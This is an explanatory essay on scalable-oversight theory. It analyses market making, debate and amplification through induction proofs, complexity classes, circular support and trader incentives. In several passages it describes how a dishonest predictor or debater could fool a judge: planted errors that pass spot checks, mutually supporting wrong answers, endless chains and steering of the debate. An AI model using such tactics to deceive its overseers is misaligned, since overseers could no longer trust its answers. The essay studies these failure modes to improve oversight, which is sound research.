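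The number of questions settled in training grows in proportion to N. For a single list, the judge saves no work, because checking all 15 questions takes the same seven additions as adding up the list directly, plus eight lookups. But the checks are independent, so different people could do them, and nobody would need to follow the whole calculation.

Any saving has to come from generalisation, meaning that training on some lists makes the predictor right on others. There are 100 million lists of eight digits, and 100,010,110 questions once the shorter lists produced by repeated halving are included. For lists of twenty digits, no training run could cover every question, so the predictor would have to learn to add. The proof requires the predictor to be right, or at least unexploitable, on questions it was not trained on, but gives no reason to expect this. Whether the predictor generalises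 this well depends on the model and the training data.

At deployment, the predictor answers alone, so nobody checks its answer. This is convenient, but a user who receives 33 gets no warning.

### Correct at the endpoint, without verification

A cautious user could try to recreate the judge's check by asking the predictor for the two halves. A sound predictor gives 9 and 22, which make 31. The predictor with the planted error gives 9 and 24, which make 33. Both pairs pass the check. To tell them apart, the user would have to know which questions to check or go through all 15, which is as much work as adding up the list.

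The proof therefore shows that the predictor's answer is correct if the predictor is unexploitable on the list and on every shorter list that halving produces. It does not give the judge a way to verify the sum. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* draws the same distinction. It counts a proposal as successful if the judge has some strategy under which every optimal model answers correctly. A person who knew that the model was optimal would have grounds to trust its answer, even if they could not confirm it. Irving and colleagues similarly noted that debate covers far fewer questions if one counts only those whose answers the judge could verify without assuming perfect play.

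One reader objected that the proof assumed too much. If we can assume that the predictor is right on all smaller questions, the reader argued, we can assume the same of debaters, and debate could then answer just as many questions. Hubinger replied that this assumption is only the inductive hypothesis. The proof starts from the predictor being right on single numbers, shows from this that it is right on pairs, and then shows from the pairs that it is right on lists of four, rather than assuming this last result.

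Hubinger is right about the logic, but each of those derivations assumes that the market is unexploitable at that level, and training has to make that assumption true. The same reader wanted a different guarantee, that training gives a reasonable signal on some class of problems while the predictor still makes mistakes. Hubinger considered this equivalent to the proof if "training signal" refers to the limit of arbitrarily large amounts of data. The two are not equivalent for a real training run, which stops well short of that limit. In the example above, training pushed the predictor that put 90% on the right total in the wrong direction.

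### The conditions

The proof uses four conditions:

- **Smaller questions.** Every quoted prediction must concern a shorter list, and the shortest lists must be ones that the judge can look up. If a chain of quotations could return to the question where it started, the induction would have no first step.
- **A judge who ignores all other arguments.** Suppose the judge also listened to estimates, and the trader pointed out that two of the entries are 9 and 6, so that eight such numbers should come to about 60. If this shifted the judge's answer even slightly, the trader could profit by moving a correct prediction away from 31. Shah thought that a judge might avoid this in arithmetic but would find it hard to avoid in general.
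- **No exploitable error on any sub-question.** All 2N − 1 answers matter, including those to questions that training never visited. Being right on most of them is not enough, because a single wrong entry changes every total that includes it.
- **Training that reaches this state.** The proof identifies the only set of answers at which the trader has nothing left to exploit. It does not show that the predictor and the trader, each adjusting to the other, will arrive there or stay there.

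## From sums to any computable question

The induction proof uses addition only when the judge combines two half-sums. In a note added to the proof, Hubinger suggested that the argument would also work for computation in general. The judge would check one step of a computer program and quote the predictor's answer for the program's next state. The induction would then cover every question a program can answer.

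### Six classes of problem

Complexity theory groups yes-or-no problems by how much time or memory an algorithm needs as the length n of the question grows. Time is polynomial if it is at most some fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if it is at most 2 raised to such a power.

| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that an algorithm solves in polynomial time | Do these numbers add up to 31? |
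| NP | Problems where every true "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Does this number have a factor between 2 and 90? |
| PSPACE | Problems that an algorithm solves with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in this game of n moves? |
| EXP | Problems that an algorithm solves in exponential time | Does this program halt within 2ⁿ steps? |
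| NEXP | Like NP, but the proof may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check | Can any input make this circuit of 2ⁿ parts, given by a short description, output "yes"? |
| R | Problems that some program always solves eventually, with no limit on time or memory | Does this program halt within 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps? |

Each class contains the ones above it. Adding a list of numbers is in P, so a polynomial-time judge could do it alone. The judge who can add only two numbers is a small-scale model of this stronger judge, who can solve any problem in P but needs help with problems outside it.

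*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses these classes to compare methods of oversight. The judge is a polynomial-time algorithm that may query the models during training, and each query counts as a single step however much computation the model does. The models can be arbitrarily powerful. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the judge has a strategy under which every optimal model answers every instance correctly.

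The judge may use a different strategy for each problem and may base it on a program that solves the problem. The judge therefore has to know a method for finding the answer but need not have time to carry it out. Every optimal set of answers must be correct, because if even one were wrong, training might end there. Hubinger's results are lower bounds, meaning that a proposal reaches at least the class shown and may reach further.

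### Shah's first estimate

Shah's objection about the long sum included an estimate that plain market making matches NP, because it needs proofs that the judge can check in full. Shah matched debate with PSPACE, following a theorem by Irving and colleagues.

A small logical game shows why debate can handle more kinds of questions. Take the claim "there is a bit x such that, for every bit y, at least one of x and y is 1". The debater defending it picks x = 1, and the opponent then picks y. Whichever bit the opponent picks, the judge sees that the condition holds. Now take the false claim "there is a bit x such that, for every bit y, x equals y". Whichever x the defender picks, the opponent picks the other bit for y and wins.

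If the debaters take turns choosing 50 bits, a full check would have to cover 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, but the debate takes only 50 moves. Every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a game, so if both debaters play perfectly, the winner's answer is correct. If we can't assume perfect play, debate can only settle problems in NP.

Shah's estimate, however, covered only plain market making. Quoted predictions change the result.

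### Checking one step of a Turing machine

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that can run any program. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite list of states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine, by a fixed rule, which symbol to write, which direction to move and which state comes next. The run ends when the machine enters an accepting state, meaning yes, or a rejecting state, meaning no.

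As an example, consider a machine that decides whether a string has an even number of 1s. It starts at the left end in the state Even and moves right one cell per step. Reading a 1 switches it between Even and Odd, and reading a 0 changes nothing. At the blank cell after the string, it accepts if the state is Even and rejects if the state is Odd. On the string 1011, the run looks like this:

| Steps taken | State | Symbol under the head | What the judge checks |
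|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Even | 1 | The rule leads to the next row, where the predictor answers no |
| 1 | Odd | 0 | The same |
| 2 | Odd | 1 | The same |
| 3 | Even | 1 | The same |
| 4 | Odd | Blank | The rule leads straight to the rejecting state |

Each row, together with the contents of the tape, is a configuration, and the predictor must be able to say how the run will end from any of them. The judge accepts two forms of argument:

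1. The answer is no (or yes), because the next step enters the rejecting (or accepting) state.
2. The answer is no (or yes), because the next step leads to a certain new configuration, and the predictor gives that answer for it.

For the original question, the judge accepts only an argument that quotes the predictor's answer for the starting configuration.

The induction is now on the number of steps left instead of the length of the list. If one step is left, the judge can check the outcome directly, so an unexploitable predictor must be right. If more steps are left, the quoted prediction is about a configuration one step nearer the end. That prediction is right by the inductive assumption, so the only acceptable argument gives the right answer. The machine has to halt, because otherwise the induction would have no last step to start from.

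These questions form a chain, whereas the halved lists formed a tree. A run of a million steps needs about a million correct predictions in a row, and an error in predicting the last configuration can spread to the predictions of all the earlier ones.

### Pointers: tapes too long to read

Each argument has to describe the tape, which may grow far longer than the judge could read. Hubinger therefore uses pointers. A pointer is a short reference to a text of any length, which may itself contain other pointers. The judge can follow a pointer to inspect a small part of the text.

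Hubinger stores the tape as two linked lists, one for each side of the head. Each item holds one symbol and a pointer to the next item further out. When the head moves right, the judge adds the symbol just written to the front of the left-hand list and takes the next symbol from the front of the right-hand list. The judge doesn't read or change the rest of the tape, so each update takes the same few operations however long the tape is. The judge's only other work is to copy out the original question.

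With pointers, market making accesses R. The judge has to be sure that nobody can alter the text a pointer refers to. Irving, who credits the idea of pointers to Christiano, regards results of this kind as "very silly", because no computer has unlimited memory. The pointers would also have to grow without limit to identify places in a text of unlimited length.

### Without pointers: one step and one cell at a time

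If the arguments may contain only ordinary text, the judge can't receive an exponentially long tape. Hubinger therefore breaks up the description of the tape as well as the run. The predictor must answer three kinds of question:

- What is the machine's final answer?
- What are the state and the symbol under the head after i steps?
- What symbol is j cells to the right or left of the head after i steps?

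In the example, the machine is in the state Even after 3 steps, with a 1 under the head. To support this, the trader quotes the predictor's answers about step 2: the state was Odd, the symbol under the head was 1, and the symbol one cell to the right was also 1. The judge looks up the rule for Odd and 1, which is to switch to Even and move right, so the symbol on the right is now under the head.

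The symbol on the right needs support too. The cell one place to the right of the head after 2 steps was two places to the right after 1 step and three places to the right at the start, so the judge can look up its starting symbol in the string 1011 and find a 1. If the machine had written to that cell during those steps, the argument would include the state and symbol at the step when it did, and the judge would use the rule to work out what the machine wrote.

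To settle the original question, the trader names a step at which the run ends. In this example, that is step 4, where the predictor gives Odd and a blank, and the rule for that pair leads to the rejecting state.

This works only if the judge can write down i and j. A run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps is far too long for anyone to follow, but about 100 binary digits are enough to number its steps. For any problem in EXP, the step numbers have polynomial length, so the judge can read them. Since the head moves at most one cell per step, j never needs to exceed the length of the run. A run of 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ steps would need step numbers with about 10³⁰ digits. The judge gives no answer to questions too long to read, so this version of the proof covers only problems in EXP.

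### The correction of July 2020

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* originally put market making without pointers in EXP and several rival proposals only in PSPACE. One rival was imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult that same model. At the optimum, the model answers as this person would. Researchers call this ideal HCH ("humans consulting HCH"). The messages between the person and the model are ordinary text in weak HCH but may contain pointers in strong HCH.

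The gap came from how Hubinger had written the proofs. The proof for weak HCH put the whole tape into each question, so the tape could be only polynomially long, which is the definition of PSPACE. A reader pointed out that the person could ask about single cells at single moments instead. Hubinger had been working on the same idea, and on 22 July 2020 published a proof that weak HCH accesses EXP. In that proof, the person calculates a time by which the run must have ended and asks for the state at that time, instead of having a trader name the step at which it ends.

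The same change raised two related proposals to EXP. In approval-based amplification, a person scores the model's answers instead of supplying answers for it to imitate. In recursive reward modelling, a second model learns to predict the evaluations a person makes with the help of AI.

| Class accessed | Proposals |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating an unaided person |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Market making with quoted predictions; imitative and approval-based amplification; recursive reward modelling |
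| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Market making or imitative amplification with pointers |

Markets are therefore not the only method that reaches EXP. The step from NP to EXP comes from letting the judge rely on the model's answers to other questions, which amplification also does. The step from EXP to R comes from pointers, and Irving later noted that pointers take debate to R too. Cross-examination helps debate in a different way, by making a debater answer each question without seeing the earlier ones. The debater then has to stick to one fixed proof, which may be exponentially long even though the judge sees only small parts of it.

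### Objections to the comparison

One reader argued that the results undermine the case for safety. Nobody can build an optimal predictor, because it would solve problems outside P, which no machine can do in practice. Arguments for a proposal's safety that are about optimal models therefore don't apply to the models that developers will train.

For EXP, the objection rests on a proof that EXP is larger than P, so any predictor that runs in polynomial time must get some instances of the hardest EXP problems wrong. By Hubinger's own induction, a trader could then exploit it on some question. The objection does not apply to sums, because a program that adds the numbers takes little compute and traders cannot exploit it.

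Hubinger agreed that arguments about the optimum do not automatically apply to real models, but did not think this counted against the proposals. Hubinger thought it meant that researchers also need guarantees that hold away from the optimum. Market making had no such guarantee at the time, so the reply identifies further research to do more than it answers the objection.

In their work on debate, Lechner and colleagues similarly think an AI system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. When a system seems to do so, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, they suggest that it has learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. They also distinguish between whether a winning strategy exists and whether a learner can find it. In their model, where debaters must learn from verdicts what the judge accepts, opposing debaters can never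 learn some problems that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

A second complaint was that nobody would use market making to simulate a Turing machine. Shah, who read the complexity classes as an analogy, therefore found Hubinger's proofs less convincing than the one for debate. The debate proof works by narrowing a disagreement, which is also why one might expect debate to reward honesty in practice. The market making proofs step through a machine's run, which is unlike how people would use market making. Hubinger also thought it reasonable to treat the proofs as something like analogies that indicate how powerful the proposals are in theory.

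Shah still saw some value in them. Shah trusts a learning algorithm more if there is a proof that it would succeed with unlimited data and computing power, though such a proof does not guarantee that it will work in practice.

The classes are also a poor guide to what a particular person can do. They describe how the resources needed grow as questions get longer, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time. Shah pointed out that a person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten conditions, although such puzzles are among the hardest problems in NP. The same person can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P.

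Another reader imagined an AI system that writes a new program for estimating the efficiency of wind turbines. The problem might always have been in P, even though nobody had found the algorithm. Much of the useful work people want from AI could be like this, and a comparison of complexity classes would miss it. Hubinger's judge doesn't have this difficulty because the strategy starts from a known program.

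The results are more useful for comparing the parts of a proposal than for predicting what a trained model could do. They show how much quoted predictions and pointers each add when everything else is ideal. One researcher doubted that R would still be the right class for market making once the model included practical obstacles, such as the limited supply of human judgements.

### Human judgement as a black box

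A polynomial-time algorithm also differs from a person in that anyone can inspect its code. Complexity theorists can represent a person by an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which introduced a debate protocol for debaters with limited computing power, uses this model. An algorithm stands for a plan written in ordinary language, and each call to the oracle stands for a question put to human judgement.

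A theorem relativises if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. In 2025, Irving argued that a result about interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions one or more powerful provers, must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

This requirement affects whether debate needs a second model. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any PSPACE problem. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas also have values at other numbers, and the verifier tests the prover's claims at random ones. Two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point, so the verifier will probably catch a false claim.

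The method fails when the formula includes a person's judgement. Suppose x records whether a contract contains a certain clause, and the formula depends on a lawyer's judgement of whether the contract is fair. The lawyer can judge the contract with the clause (x = 1) or without it (x = 0), but the method also needs a value at points such as x = 3, which corresponds to no contract. The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE avoids this problem because the debaters choose only zeros and ones and the judge looks at the resulting case. The theorem therefore relativises, meaning that it still holds when the computation can consult an oracle, such as the lawyer.

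Irving's comparison did not cover market making with quoted predictions. Hubinger's proofs seem to relativise, as long as each question to the oracle is short enough for the judge to ask. If one step of the machine consults a person, the judge can check that step by consulting the same person, and the rest of the induction is unchanged. But Irving regarded relativisation as necessary, not sufficient. A shared oracle represents the limits of human insight, but not the limits of what the models can work out.

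In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for a method that needs only one prover. They object that debate relies on two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth. Earlier work had shown that no single-prover method can relativise for all computations, because the answer may depend on every reply from the oracle. Chen and colleagues therefore limit one set of their protocols to robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the replies are wrong.

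Robustness makes spot checks effective. If more than 1% of the replies must be wrong to change the output, then when the output is false, a random sample of 300 replies has less than a 5% chance of missing every error. A long sum is not robust, so these protocols can't replace an opponent or a market for checking one.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the verifier's work further by letting it save and restore the prover's state, which is possible because the prover is a model. The verifier asks a question, rewinds the prover and asks another, so no answer can depend on the earlier questions. In a test with computations that consulted an image classifier up to 67 million times, the verifier needed a median of about 76 consultations. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that rewinding doesn't erase.

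Black-box judgement also limits what debate can do. Li and colleagues consider claims that split into sub-claims through d levels, and use a number ρ to measure how sensitive each split is to errors. They prove that any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to find a flawed sub-claim. When a list of N entries is repeatedly halved, either half can change the answer, so ρ is 2. There are log₂ N levels, so the protocol needs about N queries. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires some assumption about how human judgement works internally.

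### How little of a debate the judge must read

When the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge can do very little work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that in cross-examination, where the judge reads only the one step that a debater disputes, the number of bits the judge has to read is close to the minimum of log₂ n for any problem that a small circuit can solve.

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. If the circuit has m gates, the judge reads log₂ m bits to identify the disputed gate and three more for its stated output and two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

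The same trick works on the judge's procedure. If evaluating a debate would take the judge polynomial time, the first debater can write out that evaluation as well, and the second can point to a faulty step. The judge therefore needs to read only on the order of log n bits to decide any problem that ordinary debate can decide. The problems that can be decided this way are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input length. Choosing at random which bits to read doesn't help the judge much, since it must still read at least log₂ n − 3 of them.

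Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters know exactly how the judge decides. They leave open how much reading is necessary when the judge is a large language model, when some queries go to a person, or when the debaters have limited computing power.

In Hubinger's EXP proof, the judge reads a similar amount for each argument. If the machine runs for T steps, the judge reads step and cell numbers of about log₂ T digits, plus a few quoted symbols. But the quoted symbols are reliable only if the predictor is already right about the earlier steps and cells, and there may be about T² such questions.

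## When sub-questions are not smaller: circular support

Hubinger's induction works only if every quoted prediction is about a smaller question, so that no chain of quotations leads back to the question it started from. Shah called this requirement the DAG assumption. If each question has an arrow to every question its supporting argument quotes, the arrows must form a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which no path returns to its start.

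### Two predictions that support each other

Shah's example of a violation starts with a predictor that wrongly gives 2 for 8 − 5. The trader supports this answer by quoting the predictor's answer to 2 + 5, which is 8. When training turns to 2 + 5, the trader supports the 8 by quoting the predictor's answer to 8 − 5. The judge can confirm both quotations, and the algebra is correct, since 2 + 5 = 8 would imply 8 − 5 = 2. Anyone would notice the mistake with numbers this small, so Shah asks the reader to imagine equations so long that the judge can check the algebraic step but not the equations themselves.

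The error can spread well beyond one pair of questions. Suppose the judge accepts two forms of argument about adding and subtracting 5:

1. a − 5 is c, because the predictor gives a for c + 5.
2. c + 5 is a, because the predictor gives c for a − 5.

Now take a predictor that adds or subtracts 6 whenever the question says 5.

| Question | True answer | Predictor's answer | Prediction that the trader can quote in support |
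|---|---|---|---|
| 8 − 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 5 = 8 |
| 2 + 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 − 5 = 2 |
| 9 − 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 + 5 = 9 |
| 3 + 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 − 5 = 3 |

The trader could move the prediction for 8 − 5 away from 2 only by finding another number to which the predictor adds "5" and gets 8. No such number exists, and the same is true for every other question of this kind, so the market is unexploitable even though all its answers are wrong. The predictor's loss doesn't reveal the error either, because a judge who accepts the argument answers 2, as predicted. A predictor that added and subtracted 7 would pass the same checks, as would one that did the arithmetic correctly.

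A set of answers that the judge's checks reproduce in this way is a fixed point. Hubinger agreed that amplification can also have several fixed points if the person doesn't break problems into smaller ones. He added that whatever selects among them could then have a great deal of power over the final answer.

The order of training is one factor that could determine which answers the market reaches. Suppose the judge settles 100 + 100 by quoting the prediction for 2 × 100, and vice versa. The predictor starts with 150 for the addition and 200 for the multiplication. If training starts with the addition, the trader quotes the 200 and both answers end up right; if it starts with the multiplication, the trader quotes the 150 and both end up wrong. In either case, the predictions then stop changing. In a real training run, the model's earlier training could matter as much as the order of the questions,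 because it determines the predictor's starting answers.

### Imposing a descending order

Hubinger replied that the judge should be able, at least in theory, to ensure a descending order for any computable claim. The Turing machine proof does so by counting the steps left in the run. For 8 − 5, the judge could require each step to subtract 1 from both numbers. The answer to 8 − 5 then depends on 7 − 4, which depends on 6 − 3, then 5 − 2, 4 − 1 and 3 − 0, which the judge knows to be 3. If the judge accepts no other form of argument, the trader cannot make a circular one.

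Shah did not expect a judge to manage this in practice. Shah compared it to saying that a person could in theory provide a perfect reward that captures everything the person wants. The objection is strongest where nobody knows a procedure for finding the answer, because the judge would have to invent an order for each new kind of question, and recognise and reject every argument that broke it.

The order must also end, and ruling out circles does not guarantee that it will. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, described a debater who claims that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. Asked about 2 + 3, the debater can say that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on forever. No claim repeats, so the arrows form a DAG, but they never reach a fact that the judge can check. A predictor that answered n + 3 to every question of the form 2 + n would always be wrong, but each answer would support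 the one before it.

### A smaller budget is not a smaller question

A designer could force every chain to end by limiting its length. Shah used an example from amplification to show why this isn't enough. Suppose that in HCH, the chain of people consulting people that amplification aims at, each person has a smaller budget than the one before:

- The first person, with a budget of 3, has to find 100 + 100 and asks the second for 2 × 100.
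- The second, with a budget of 2, asks the third for 100 + 100.
- The third, with a budget of 1, answers 150.

The others pass the 150 back up, and it becomes the final answer. The limit removes the circle, and with it the choice between several fixed points, but the answer is now whatever the last person guesses. Larger budgets don't help as long as people keep breaking the question down in the same way, because the last person still faces a question as hard as the original.

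Shah traced the problem to missing context. The third person can't see that someone further up is already working on 100 + 100. Passing the whole history down would reveal the repetition, though each person would then have more to read.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a similar regress in their work on markets for information. A buyer deciding what information to buy may want information about that decision, and then has to decide what to buy for that purpose too. They call the unlimited version "an ill-defined infinite recursion" and stop it at a fixed depth, where the buyer chooses without further advice.

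Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also show that missing context can lead to a worse decision even when the chain ends. In their example, a diner can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice, and can buy the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. While deciding which of these facts to buy, the diner can also learn that boiling removes the toxins. If this fact is no longer available when the diner chooses the meal, the best plan is to buy only the warning about legumes and eat the rice, although boiled legumes would be better. They therefore let the buyer keep everything bought at earlier stages. For the people in Shah's chain, the equivalent would be to keep the history of the question.

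### Other routes to the truth

Shah also suggested that circles might not matter much, because most true claims can be argued for in a huge number of ways, and it is very unlikely that all of them would fail in the same direction. The trader would eventually find an argument that broke the circle. Shah was unsure whether this would happen, and both Shah and Hubinger wanted to see experiments.

Agreement among routes is stronger evidence if the routes fail independently. If ten routes each had an independent 20% chance of leading to the same wrong answer, all ten would do so about once in ten million cases. If one flaw lay behind all of them, it would happen in 20% of cases. In market making, a single model supplies every quoted prediction, so shared flaws are likely. Suppose the predictor that mistakes 5 for 6 is checked on 8 − 5. One route starts from 9 − 5, which the predictor gives as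 3, and subtracts 1 to get 2. Another starts from 10 − 5, which it gives as 4, and subtracts 2 to get the same wrong answer. Only a route that avoids the number 5, such as 8 − 4 = 4 followed by 4 − 1 = 3, contradicts it.

Even then, the judge has to decide which route to believe. Beth Barnes and colleagues met this difficulty in a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. One argument was that, without friction, it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The other used Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to conclude that water would squirt further from one pipe. Barnes, who played both sides, was fairly sure the second argument was wrong but could not find the flaw. A judge might well have found the argument about perpetual motion more convincing. But the researchers did not want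 judges to decide by comparing the overall strength of two large arguments, because they doubted this would work on subjects the judge doesn't understand.

The reader who expected correct answers to "creep up" from small cases suggested that the judge should choose by finding a forward calculation more convincing than an argument that works backwards from a result. If the trader has used 2 + 5 = 8 to argue that 8 − 5 = 2, it can earn a reward in the next round by counting down from 7 − 4 instead. This requires less of the judge than Hubinger's strategy, since the judge may listen to circular arguments as long as a forward calculation overrides them. It still requires the predictor to be right about 7 − 4, so correct answers have to spread from smaller cases to larger ones.

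The reader conceded that this is much less natural where it isn't obvious what counts as a simpler case. Shah answered that this had been the main objection, and that an example from outside arithmetic would have made it clearer. Shah thought the DAG assumption was probably safe for simple algorithmic problems, such as those Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei used to test amplification.

### Which question is simpler?

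One of the physics questions that Barnes and colleagues used is an example of this. An ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

A trader could support "fall" by quoting a prediction that the meltwater takes up less room than the submerged part of the ice did. If asked about the meltwater, it could quote the prediction that the level falls. The judge can see that each claim implies the other, but neither question is simpler than the other. The correct answers, that the level stays the same and that the meltwater exactly fills the space the submerged ice took up, support each other just as well.

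Archimedes' principle answers the question about the ice cube. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and melting hardly changes the weight because the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so the level stays the same. But a judge who doesn't know the principle has to decide whether it counts as a smaller question than the one about the ice cube. It covers ships and corks as well as ice, so in one sense it is larger. The trader could also support the principle by quoting predictions about particular floating objects, including this ice cube, since people reason from cases to laws as well as from laws to cases. The judge can compare the sizes of questions about a list by counting entries, but there is no such count for a physical principle.

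Practical questions have the same difficulty. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes used the choice of a travel destination to compare amplification with debate. The best destination and the best dates depend partly on each other. A predictor might recommend Norway because it predicts a trip in February, and February because it predicts a trip to Norway, even though Greece in June would suit the traveller better. Settling either the dates or the destination first would break the circle, but the order could affect which holiday is chosen. In Barnes's debate version, each model proposes a destination and criticises the other's case, for instance by pointing out that the traveller's passport wouldn't be ready in time.

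### An opponent who can point out the circle

Shah thought debate was less vulnerable to circular support because the judge sees a whole path through the argument. A debater who claims that 8 − 5 = 2 has to defend it with 2 + 5 = 8, and then defend that with 8 − 5 = 2. The opponent can point out that the third claim repeats the first. In market making, the two claims belong to different questions with separate transcripts, so the judge can read either one without seeing that the support is circular.

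A circle longer than the debate would go unnoticed. Shah hoped that such a circle would lead to a stalemate rather than a win for the dishonest side. He also hoped that short debates could settle most important questions, and that a debater could counter such tactics by warning early that the debate was too short to decide the issue. Demski did not see why this was grounds for optimism. Shah replied that the point was comparative, since debate had at least one defence against circles that amplification and market making lacked.

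Debate also requires less of the judge. Shah noted elsewhere that in amplification a person must find a good way to break the question down, whereas in debate the models find it and the person only has to verify it. Hubinger's strategy for market making is closer to amplification in this respect, because the judge fixes the acceptable forms of argument in advance.

Barnes proposed a rule that doesn't require anyone to point out circular support. A debater must give up some score to have a claim examined further, and the judge trusts a claim by default only if both debaters agree on it. Shah worried that the honest debater would have to give up score to expose a circular argument. Barnes explained that the honest debater could give a different answer and leave the other side to give up score supporting its own.

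Suppose the debaters disagree about 8 − 5 and the rules allow six further levels of examination.

| Answer | Claims examined in its support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 − 4, 6 − 3, 5 − 2, 4 − 1, 3 − 0 | Reaches a fact that the judge can check |
| 2, with circular support | 2 + 5, 8 − 5, 2 + 5, 8 − 5, 2 + 5, 8 − 5 | Runs out of levels |
| 2, with endless support | 9 − 6, 10 − 7, 11 − 8, 12 − 9, 13 − 10, 14 − 11 | Runs out of levels |

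The honest debater accepts the penalty for five levels because they lead to a win. A dishonest debater who accepts the penalty for six levels without reaching a checkable fact loses. One who refuses the penalty leaves the judge with an unsupported answer, which the judge has no reason to trust. The rule therefore treats circular support and endless chains alike. An answer with only circular or endless support loses to one whose support ends in a checkable fact, and draws with one that has no support.

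Under this defence, some true answers also count as unsupported. With four levels instead of six, the honest debater could not reach 3 − 0. Barnes acknowledged that the rules don't give debaters an incentive to be honest if no argument that a person can understand ends within the limit. In theory, cross-examination can remove this restriction, because the opponent can then also point to a branch that never ends. But for very large arguments, this requires debaters with unlimited computing power.

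The rules that Barnes and colleagues published limit the debate's depth but do not mention a payment. They also let the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to examine next, as a deliberately harsh test. Demski pointed out that this debater could use the choice to keep the discussion on its own endless argument and away from the honest side's finite one. Shah suggested examining both sides' arguments in parallel, which would only double the work.

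Market making has no comparable penalty. Hubinger's trader earns a reward whenever the prediction moves, even if the argument that moved it quotes a prediction whose support is circular. The judge therefore has to exclude such arguments or know which other arguments should override them.

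## Whether the trader's incentives lead to the right equilibrium

Even when every sub-question is smaller than the last, training still has to bring the predictor to the right answers and keep it there. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* acknowledges that at the equilibrium in Hubinger's proof, the trader gets no reward, and only the arguments it could make keep the predictor from changing its answers. But a trader that gets no reward for arguing may stop, leaving the judge with no arguments to read.

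### When the trader stays silent

If the transcript is empty, the predictor's target is whatever the judge would have answered without help.

Suppose the question is whether the eight numbers in the earlier list add up to 31, and there is room for only one argument. The judge answers 1, a certain yes, after reading the accepted argument, but 0.5 after reading nothing, because the judge can't add the list. The trader's reward is how far the prediction moves, and after the trader's turn the predictor correctly forecasts the judge's answer.

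| Opening prediction | Reward for the accepted argument | Reward for silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the predictor opens at 1, which is correct, the trader does best by staying silent. As silence becomes more common, training lowers the opening prediction until arguing brings a higher reward than silence again. The rewards for arguing and silence are equal only when the opening prediction is 0.75, which is the right forecast if the trader argues half the time. Training might settle at 0.75 or circle around it, but it would not settle at 1.

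The induction proof therefore needs a rule that stops the trader from profiting by staying silent, such as the earlier suggestion to discard every run without an accepted argument. Alternatively, the judge could respond to silence by repeating the predictor's current answer. The trader would then earn nothing by staying silent, whatever the opening prediction, but would still earn a reward for the accepted argument whenever the predictor was wrong.

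### A hundred coins and ten arguments

Shah gave an example in which the trader keeps talking and the predictor still doesn't settle on the truth. Someone has flipped some coins, and the question is how many came up heads. Both models can see all the coins, but the judge can look at only one at a time. At the end, the judge reports the number of heads seen plus half the number of unseen coins. This is a sensible estimate if the trader chose at random which coins to reveal.

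With 100 coins and no arguments, the judge answers 50. Revealing a head raises the answer to 1 + 99/2 = 50.5, and revealing a tail lowers it to 49.5. Each additional coin revealed also moves the answer by 0.5. If the transcript has room for ten arguments, the judge's final answer must lie between 45 (ten tails) and 55 (ten heads).

Now suppose 60 of the coins are heads. The judge can't reach 60, so training penalises predicting 60. If the trader picks coins at random, it reveals six heads on average, and the judge's average answer is 6 + 45 = 51. A predictor that has learned this opens at 51. A head then moves it to about 51.36 and a tail to about 50.45. These moves are a little smaller on average than the judge's, because each coin revealed slightly changes the odds for the next. Over ten steps, the trader earns about 4.6 in total. It would have earned nothing if the predictor had predicted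 the final answer from the start.

The trader can do slightly better than picking at random, since at the first step a tail earns 0.55 and a head only 0.36. A trader that notices this will reveal more tails. The predictor then learns to expect tails and lowers its opening estimate, which makes heads more profitable. The trader has a reason to change its strategy unless it reveals heads and tails with equal probability at each step. In that case, a head and a tail each earn exactly 0.5, and the predictor opens at 50. It would also open at 50 if 30 or 80 of the coins were heads. As long as there are at least ten coins of each kind, the prediction contains no information about the number of heads.

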